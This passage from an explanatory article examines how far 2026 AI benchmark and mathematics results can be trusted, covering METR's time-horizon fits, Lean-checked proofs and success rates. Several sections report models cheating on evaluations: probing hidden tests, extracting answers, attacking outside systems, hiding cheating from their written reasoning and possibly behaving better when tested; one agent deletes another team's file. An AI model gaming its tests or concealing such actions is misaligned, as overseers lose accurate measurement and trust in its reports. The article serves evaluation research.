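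Newer benchmarks need checking too. *TestJack* (2026) automatically audited DeepSWE, a set of 113 coding tasks, and found that the instructions for 29 of them left out a requirement. It counted a requirement as ambiguous if the instructions did not state it and most of the models that passed the official tests had ignored it. Maintainers could clarify these instructions as Scale AI's engineers did, but someone has to keep correcting the tasks as stronger models expose more faults. Koyejo says most benchmark organizations accept the need for more reliable tests but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

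## Whether a score survives a model that cheats on the test

Faulty tests and memorized answers can distort a score even when a model does each task as intended. The second question on which the five views differ is whether an honest outsider with a sound method can still measure a model that cheats. METR ran into this problem in June 2026 with the time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress.

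### What a time horizon is

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

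P = 1/(1 + e^(k(ln t − ln h)))

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time people need for the task, k determines how steeply P falls as t increases, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though many readers think it means how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The task times come from people who were new to the project, so an employee who knows the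 code would often be faster.

The measure is weakest on long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how errors in the human times affect the results. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon.

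Equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a model can go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Three results for one model

METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run in the same basic scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

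METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the middle interval runs from under two days of work to more than five years. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a far wider gap than errors in measuring how long people take would likely produce.

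A small invented example shows how a few long tasks can do this. Suppose a model attempts 24 tasks once each. It solves nine of ten one-hour tasks and eight of ten four-hour tasks. Of four 16-hour tasks, it solves one honestly, fails one and cheats on two. Fitting the logistic curve by the standard method (maximum likelihood) gives these results:

| Treatment of the two cheats | Score on 16-hour tasks | Fitted time horizon |
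|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 1 of 4 | 9 hours |
| Discard | 1 of 2 | 21 hours |
| Count as successes | 3 of 4 | 172 hours |

The 20 shorter tasks are the same in every row. They show that the model usually succeeds on tasks of up to four hours, but only the 16-hour tasks show how quickly its success falls off after that. With both cheats counted as successes, the curve is still at about 72% for 16-hour tasks and falling slowly. It reaches 50% only at 172 hours, more than ten times the length of the longest task.

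None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a score if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts would be fair if the model cheated at random, but a model may cheat mostly when stuck, and then the discarded tasks are the ones it would have failed. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

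METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Even without cheating, METR's tasks were already too easy for the best models. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in the year, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling that measurement "extremely noisy".

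METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The model might have cheated on OpenAI's benchmarks too, but undetected cheating would normally raise its scores, so if it didn't score far ahead of its rivals, it probably wasn't far ahead. This argument assumes that OpenAI tested the model properly and shared the relevant results, and the long-term trend can't rule out a sudden jump.

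### Perfect scores without solving a task

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents with a program they had built to look for ways to get credit without doing the work. The program did not solve a single task, but *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of the benchmarks. It got about 98% on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer.

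The team traced these results to seven kinds of design fault, which daily.dev lists. The most basic is failing to separate the agent from the grader, which lets the agent interfere with its own grading. Some benchmarks delivered the answers along with the tasks. Some graders ran untrusted material as if it were their own code, or accepted results from code under the agent's control. The remaining faults were comparing text too loosely, calculating scores incorrectly, and letting the agent's words influence an AI judge. Hao Wang, the doctoral student who led the work, blames a lack of careful design. He says many agent benchmarks skip the design stage that ordinary software projects have.

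The study shows that these tests can be gamed, but not that anyone gamed the scores companies published, because the Berkeley program was built only to find such faults. The program scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best published score two months earlier was 80.9%, which is some evidence that the leading models weren't using a trick that works on every task. They could still have gamed a few tasks, and the totals wouldn't show it.

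Evidence that models cheat during tests has to come from records of their behavior, and many cases have been recorded. Buntz notes that METR found cheating by older models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. On certain tasks where the model could see the scoring program, the rate reached 100% of runs. NIST collected other cases late that year. Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents searching a project's history for information about later versions of the code. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts how OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 in search of benchmark answers.

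The 15% drop is one of the few measurements of how much cheating added to a score. Most studies count how often models try to cheat, but an attempt raises a score only if it works and nobody catches it.

### How often models try

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. The model may attack only its target. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all the models AISI had examined sometimes tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the exercise or probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on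 how a developer trains its model.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found similar behavior outside cybersecurity. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, they built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model could score highly by doing something unintended. All the models they tested exploited most of the settings at rates too high to ignore. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often.

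A grader that rewards cheating helps some companies' models far more than others. It can therefore change how models rank, unlike a bias that affects every model equally. NIST points out that such a grader in effect penalizes models that follow the purpose of the instructions.

Measured cheating rates also depend on what counts as cheating and which tasks researchers examine. NIST counts any solution the evaluator didn't intend, whether or not the model could have known it was unintended, because the score is wrong either way. AISI counts only actions outside a task's scope or against its rules. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites a much lower figure from OpenAI for a broader kind of misbehavior. In simulations based on OpenAI employees' real coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did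 something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400. A model can therefore behave well in most ordinary work and still spoil a measurement that depends on a few very hard tasks.

### Separate graders and read transcripts

Test designers can remove many of the faults the Berkeley team found if they keep the grader and the answers on a system the agent can't reach. An AISI test in which a setup mistake made the task impossible shows why this matters. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

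Separation can't stop a model with web access from looking up a published solution. Scale AI's engineers prevented this in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro by cutting off internet access, but doing so also rules out tasks that require the web.

Evaluators therefore also read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs, and has several people review each one. A full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results. As far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in any of them.

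That last assurance can cover only the cheating that reviewers recognize, and a few misses can matter. If the reviewers in the invented example caught one of the two cheats and credited the other as a success, the horizon would be 19 hours instead of 9.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the record of its actions. In AISI's experiments, models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating at all. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write out, rarely wrote any for the cheating step. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

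### A second set of checks

A test can also include checks that the agent doesn't know about. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating-system kernel. The agent could see one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked together, as the instructions demanded. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping records and filtering them one at a time, while a hidden test would require all three in one query. The researchers measured the gap

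Δ = s(visible) − s(hidden),

where each s is the share of tests passed. An agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones has a gap of 43 points.

All the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden scores was about 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. Gaps were larger on bigger tasks. The largest was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with over 25,000 lines. One agent had written a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored answers for the test inputs.

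Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", a common term for gaming a score. This probably overstates the amount of cheating. A weak programmer may build ten features that work separately but fail, without cheating, to make them work together, and weaker models did have larger gaps. With or without cheating, the hidden score is the better guide to whether the software works. But the hidden tests have to stay out of the agent's reach. METR's tasks also had hidden tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol found out about some of them.

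### METR's harder tasks

When METR expanded its suite in January, it removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to game. In November 2026 it released results on new tasks, many of them much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

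Adding harder tasks makes cheating affect the score less, because they show where a model fails. Suppose the model in the invented example also attempts four 64-hour tasks and fails them all without cheating. Its time horizon is then 8 hours if its two earlier cheats count as failures and 15 hours if they count as successes, compared with 9 and 172 hours without the extra tasks. This works only if the model doesn't pass the new tasks by cheating too, so evaluators still have to read the transcripts.

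The November results also help show which of the June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was closest. If no public model had a horizon above 27 hours in November, GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to have had one of 270 hours five months earlier, and even 71 looks too high. At the reported pace, 11.3 hours would grow to 27 in about four and a half months, roughly the time between the two reports. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure therefore seems to have given about the right answer. This check is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, and it wasn't possible until the November results were available.

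METR also added tasks that a program can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. A human judge is harder to trick through a software bug than an automatic grader, but is slower and more expensive. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how well a model would choose a research question.

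### Do newer models cheat less?

The best remedy would be models that don't try to cheat, and there are signs of progress toward that. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorized or destructive actions, such as getting around controls, in realistic work settings.

Outside evidence followed on December 1, when the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards. The tracker's cheating test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. According to InternetUA, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, while Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%.

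The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be luck, but the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could be. With 125 runs, the minimum this design implies, 0.8% would be a single case of cheating, and the 95% interval would extend to about 4.4%.

Gray Swan's rates don't show how much cheating inflates a benchmark score, because they cover a wider range of behavior. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault in an assistant, but it wouldn't necessarily raise a score. The low rates still help evaluators, because a model that seldom takes forbidden shortcuts leaves fewer doubtful runs to review.

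A low rate could also mean that a model recognizes tests of its honesty and behaves better during them. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Transformer reports that OpenAI acknowledged the model might be less aware of tests or might recognize them without mentioning it. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by looking for cheating in ordinary capability tests, which give the model no particular sign that anyone is checking its honesty.

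## What successes show when failures are not counted

A model that proves one hard theorem has shown that it can do so at least once. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the best AI results in mathematics an "existence proof" in this sense. Working out how often a model succeeds also requires knowing how many problems or attempts the successes came from. Ten solved problems out of twelve would be a very different record from ten out of five thousand. This is the third question on which the five views disagree, because people who trust checkable results tend to point to single successes, while people who favor tests want to know what a model usually does.

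### Ten results from an unknown number of tries

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, "a selection of ten results" found by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The results included new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high-dimensional space. OpenAI said that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, and that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total.

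OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had tried. Willison (2026) noticed the omission, though he read the $2,000 as the cost of each solution. Noam Brown of OpenAI then confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on any of them, but he did not say how many. Mowshowitz quotes his remark in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

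The only estimate of how many problems OpenAI tried is a rumor, "something like 500 problems", which the mathematician Frank Calegari repeated in *OpenAI, updated* (2026), on his blog Persiflage. He could not vouch for the source, but thought the number was within the expected range. If it is right, the model solved 2% of the problems. If each failure also cost $200, the whole search cost $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. Failures may well cost more, because an agent stops when it finds a proof but otherwise runs until it has used its whole budget.

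Picking ten successes from an unknown number of attempts is similar to testing many model versions privately and publishing only the best score. But a correct proof is still correct no matter how many other attempts failed, whereas a lucky benchmark score overstates what the model can do.

The August results are much weaker evidence that Astra was better than existing models. Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had no control group. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI should have tried its older model, Sol, on a similar budget, but he still credits Astra with showing which problems could be solved.

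The score of ten to five doesn't measure the gap between the two models. The list contains only problems that Astra had solved, so Astra could not have scored less than ten, and it leaves out any problem that only Fable could solve. But Alpöge knew that an AI could solve all ten, so he didn't have to spend money on hopeless ones.

### Four thousand problems in October

OpenAI disclosed much more about its next collection. On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single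 agent.

The release therefore reports success or progress on 372 of 4,000 problems, or about 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solutions of special cases for another 27%. The full solutions make up about 6% of the 4,000 problems.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the company paid for nearly 11 attempts per result, and each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 counting failures. That would still be cheap for a problem mathematicians have worked on for decades.

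The average is a poor guide to the most famous result in the collection. The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved at the time, places certain values called zeros on the center line of a vertical strip. Nobody had excluded zeros from any band of fixed width within the strip, and the model's 199-page paper excluded them from a quarter of the strip. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". But OpenAI says the result did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing, so neither the 9% nor the average cost applies to it.

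A success rate also depends on how hard the listed problems are. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but solving 9% of one list can be a greater achievement than solving 45% of an easier one. Although anyone can check a proof, outsiders can't check a count of failures without access to the model. Readers have to take OpenAI's word for the 4,000, as they do for an ordinary benchmark score.

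### Why a large search needs a strict checker

A language model's failed attempts rarely look like failures. The Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams told Scientific American that a model given a research problem will produce a solution "90 percent of the time" and sound confident about it. Someone then has to check which of the proofs are correct.

Suppose the model attempted a proof for each of the 4,000 problems, and 372 of the proofs were correct. If a checker accepted all of the correct proofs and 1% of the other 3,628, about 36 incorrect proofs would be published with the 372 correct ones, so one published proof in eleven would be wrong. With the same checker, that share would be much higher if correct proofs were rarer.

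| Correct proofs among 4,000 | False proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 372 | 36 | 9% |
| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 4 | 40 | 91% |

The hardest problems are like the bottom row, where a checker that was wrong once in a thousand times would still accept four false proofs, as many as there are true ones. A company that searches thousands of famous problems for a few solutions therefore needs a far stricter checker than a teacher grading homework does, because most homework answers are right.

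The 1% is invented, and the October release's real error rate is unknown. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error that broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more that had needed repairs, which they call normal for research at this level. The three withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the 722, but that counts only the errors that came to light in one day. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. In notes published with the papers, OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

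Errors can also spread, since the papers build on one another. One manuscript argues that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and this argument depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, there would be only an 86% chance that all three were right.

### First Proof

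The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the resulting record "a numerator without a denominator". Outsiders could fix this by choosing the problems before anyone knows which ones AI can solve, and then counting every outcome.

First Proof, the challenge in which Martin Hairer overlooked a partial proof on his old website, began in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research. They had already solved the questions but not published the solutions, so they knew that each had an answer and roughly how hard it was to find. Entrants had one week. Williams said that was less time than she and a coauthor had needed to solve hers, which made it unlikely that people were solving the questions without AI.

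Many claimed solutions arrived. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked at many of them and found most bogus, though a few might be correct. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed six correct solutions and later said that at least five were probably right. Experts had reviewed the model's output and asked it to expand on some answers, but OpenAI says it gave the model no proof strategies.

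Ten problems are a small sample, but OpenAI did not choose them, and everyone could see which ones its model had missed. The proofs were also hard to check, even for a company with expert reviewers and every reason to be careful. OpenAI had been too confident about one of its six proofs and lowered its count to five.

In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, which removed any doubt about human help. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions as a journal would. Each submission had two or three referees, and names were hidden on both sides. The referees judged originality, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed.

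The seven-in-ten figure is a best-of-four result. If each system made at most one submission per problem, the number that passed could be from 7 to 28 of the 39, or 18% to 72%. A mathematician with access to only one of the four systems would want to know that system's pass rate, which could be well below seven in ten.

### The same Erdős problems for every model

First Proof's questions had known answers and fairly short proofs, so they may be too easy for the newest models. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose a harder list for Epoch AI. From the 652 problems still unsolved in August 2026, he picked the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean.

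Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a prerelease version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's two successful attempts cost $465 together, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000. Counting the failures, each solved problem cost about $10,000, more than 40 times the average cost of a successful attempt. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for its ten August results also leaves out the failures.

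Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups. The table includes the original run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Astra's 3% is therefore an average of very different chances on different problems. Astra solves two of them nearly every time, three others now and then, and the other 63 apparently never or very rarely.

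This also helps in comparing the models. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, so an equally able model is unlikely to have missed both. If each attempt had only a small chance of success, a score of two against zero could easily be luck.

With larger budgets, Astra solved five problems in total, or 7%, at a cost of over $220,000. Each of the three additional problems cost at least $300 to solve, so the benchmark's limit had ruled them out. Models also had to translate every argument into Lean, which can take more work than finding the argument. For both reasons, the 3% probably understates how many of these problems Astra could solve with an unlimited budget.

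### Unsolved problems sorted by importance

A percentage score counts all solved problems equally, although one may be a curiosity and another may change a field. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate project from the original FrontierMath test, Epoch AI asks mathematicians to rate each problem's importance in advance. *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of a 14-problem pilot, gives an example from each of four tiers.

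| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Construct a network that improves a bound on one kind of Ramsey number |
| Solid result | Construct certain geometric surfaces with as many singular points as desired |
| Major advance | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetries of the group M23 |
| Breakthrough | Find an algorithm that decides whether a knot's unknotting number is one |

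The contributors also estimated how long the best-qualified mathematician would need to have a 50% chance of success. Their answers ranged from a few weeks to ten years, though they warned that these guesses might be worthless.

A computer program checks each proposed solution. If someone submits a polynomial of degree 23, the program can quickly test whether it has the right symmetries. Some problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test case by case. For these, the solver submits an algorithm, and the program runs it on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Passing this test is strong evidence of a general solution but not a proof.

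Writing these programs is difficult, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. By September the collection had grown to 50 problems. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. If so, 5 to 20 of the 50 are impossible, and a system that solved 15 would have solved 30% of the list but between a third and a half of the solvable problems.

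In Epoch AI's first informal trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions of the open problems with known answers, but showed little promise on the open problems themselves. Epoch AI removes a problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the answer. The benchmark therefore doesn't produce a score for comparing models. It is meant to support statements such as "AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but no major ones", which are less exact than a percentage but often more useful.

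Epoch AI also listed in advance the circumstances in which a solution would count for less. For example, a person might have supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper might have contained most of the answer, or a company might have used a month of supercomputer time on a plain search. The written list makes it harder for skeptics to invent new objections after a success, and for companies to ignore the ones already listed.

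### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models that solve research problems can still be unreliable on simple ones. On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of easy questions in areas such as school arithmetic, reading comprehension and logic. A model answers each question repeatedly and earns credit only if every answer is correct.

*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 92.4% of the questions correctly on every try. When one correct answer in several tries was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. So the leading models could answer almost every question, but the best of them gave both right and wrong answers to about one in fourteen.

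Small error rates like these add up in long jobs. An agent that gets each simple step right 97% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will finish 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time.

Rojas cautions that a high score on easy questions is weak evidence of how well a model handles messy research or a long coding task. The scores also depend on how much computing a model uses for each answer, so the ranking could change as developers adjust that setting.

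### When one success is enough

Some people reply that failures hardly matter for discovery. Nobody judges a mathematician by the number of failed ideas, and a correct proof is as useful after 4,000 attempts as after one. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood their ideas could do new things with them. Epoch AI published Astra's extra solutions outside the benchmark because they are mathematically interesting regardless of how the model found them.

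This is right about the value of a discovery, but a research institute that wants to buy more discoveries still needs to know how often the search succeeds. It pays for the failures too, and its experts have to check whatever the search produces.

Others draw a broader conclusion from single successes. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Nabeel Qureshi, who calls mathematics and computer security "existence proofs for superhuman intelligence" and says skeptics now need a strong argument for why other intellectual work would be harder. One such argument is that a computer can check a proof or a break-in, so a model can fail many times and keep the one attempt that works. Most office work can't be checked this way, and Epoch AI found in November that no model did any of Epoch's own tasks to the standard it sets for employees.

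The reply is strongest when the concern is danger. One confirmed success disproves a developer's claim that its model cannot do something harmful, and a low success rate offers little reassurance if an attacker can keep trying. A model that breaks into a certain kind of system on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. An attacker who is detected after one try has only the 1% chance, so repeated attempts help most when they take few resources, success is obvious and failure doesn't alert the defenders.

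A tester therefore needs to count failures even when looking for a single success. If a model fails a dangerous task 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

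## What a computer-checked proof establishes

The AI results that are hardest to dispute, such as the Riemann hypothesis, come with a proof that a computer has checked in Lean. Finally, the five views differ on whether this check puts a result beyond doubt, and on which claim the computer has checked.

### How Lean works

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever tried to publish an article written that way, because ordinary proofs skip whatever an expert can fill in. Lean needs every step. This short file proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

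```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = k + k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if some natural number k satisfies n = k + k. The next two lines are the formal statement. They contain the theorem's name, the two numbers a and b, the assumptions that both are even, and the conclusion that a + b is even. The proof starts after the second ":=". Its two "obtain" lines write a as k + k and b as m + m. The last line gives k + m as half of a + b and uses "omega", a program that comes with Lean, to do the arithmetic.

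Omega, like any other part of Lean, could have a bug. But it only proposes a fully detailed proof, which a much smaller program called the kernel then checks step by step. If omega made a mistake, the kernel would reject the proof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that a user therefore has to trust only the kernel, and can also export a proof and run it through other checkers.

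Proofs in Lean usually build on Mathlib, its shared library, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor and runs to roughly 500,000 lines. In 2026 AI took over much of the translation from prose into code, which mathematicians call autoformalization. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalizing the modern version of Andrew Wiles's argument, notes in Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that Claude's proof follows a 1995 account instead.

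### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Buzzard, who works at Imperial College London, set out four questions about AI-written Lean code on November 12, 2026, in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He starts with whether the formal statement says the same thing as the paper. To show how it can fail, he gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. With the letters changed, it amounts to the first of these two definitions:

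```
def FermatWrong : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : Nat, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n

def FermatRight : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : Nat, 0 < x → 0 < y → 0 < z → 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A version stated for all of Lean's natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Its definition still compiles because it only describes the claim, but no proof of the claim would compile.

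A successful proof thus guards against mistakes that make the statement false, but not against mistakes that make it too easy to prove. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version requires only that the sum of the primes minus the target be zero under Lean's subtraction for natural numbers, which stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 upward, although they add up to only one of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the statement as written is true.

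Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the claimed result of paper 194 is a fully general proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself.

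OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were finished. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the papers. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not done all the checks for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. A reader who sees "comes with a Lean proof" beside one of these results still needs to find out which theorem the code proves.

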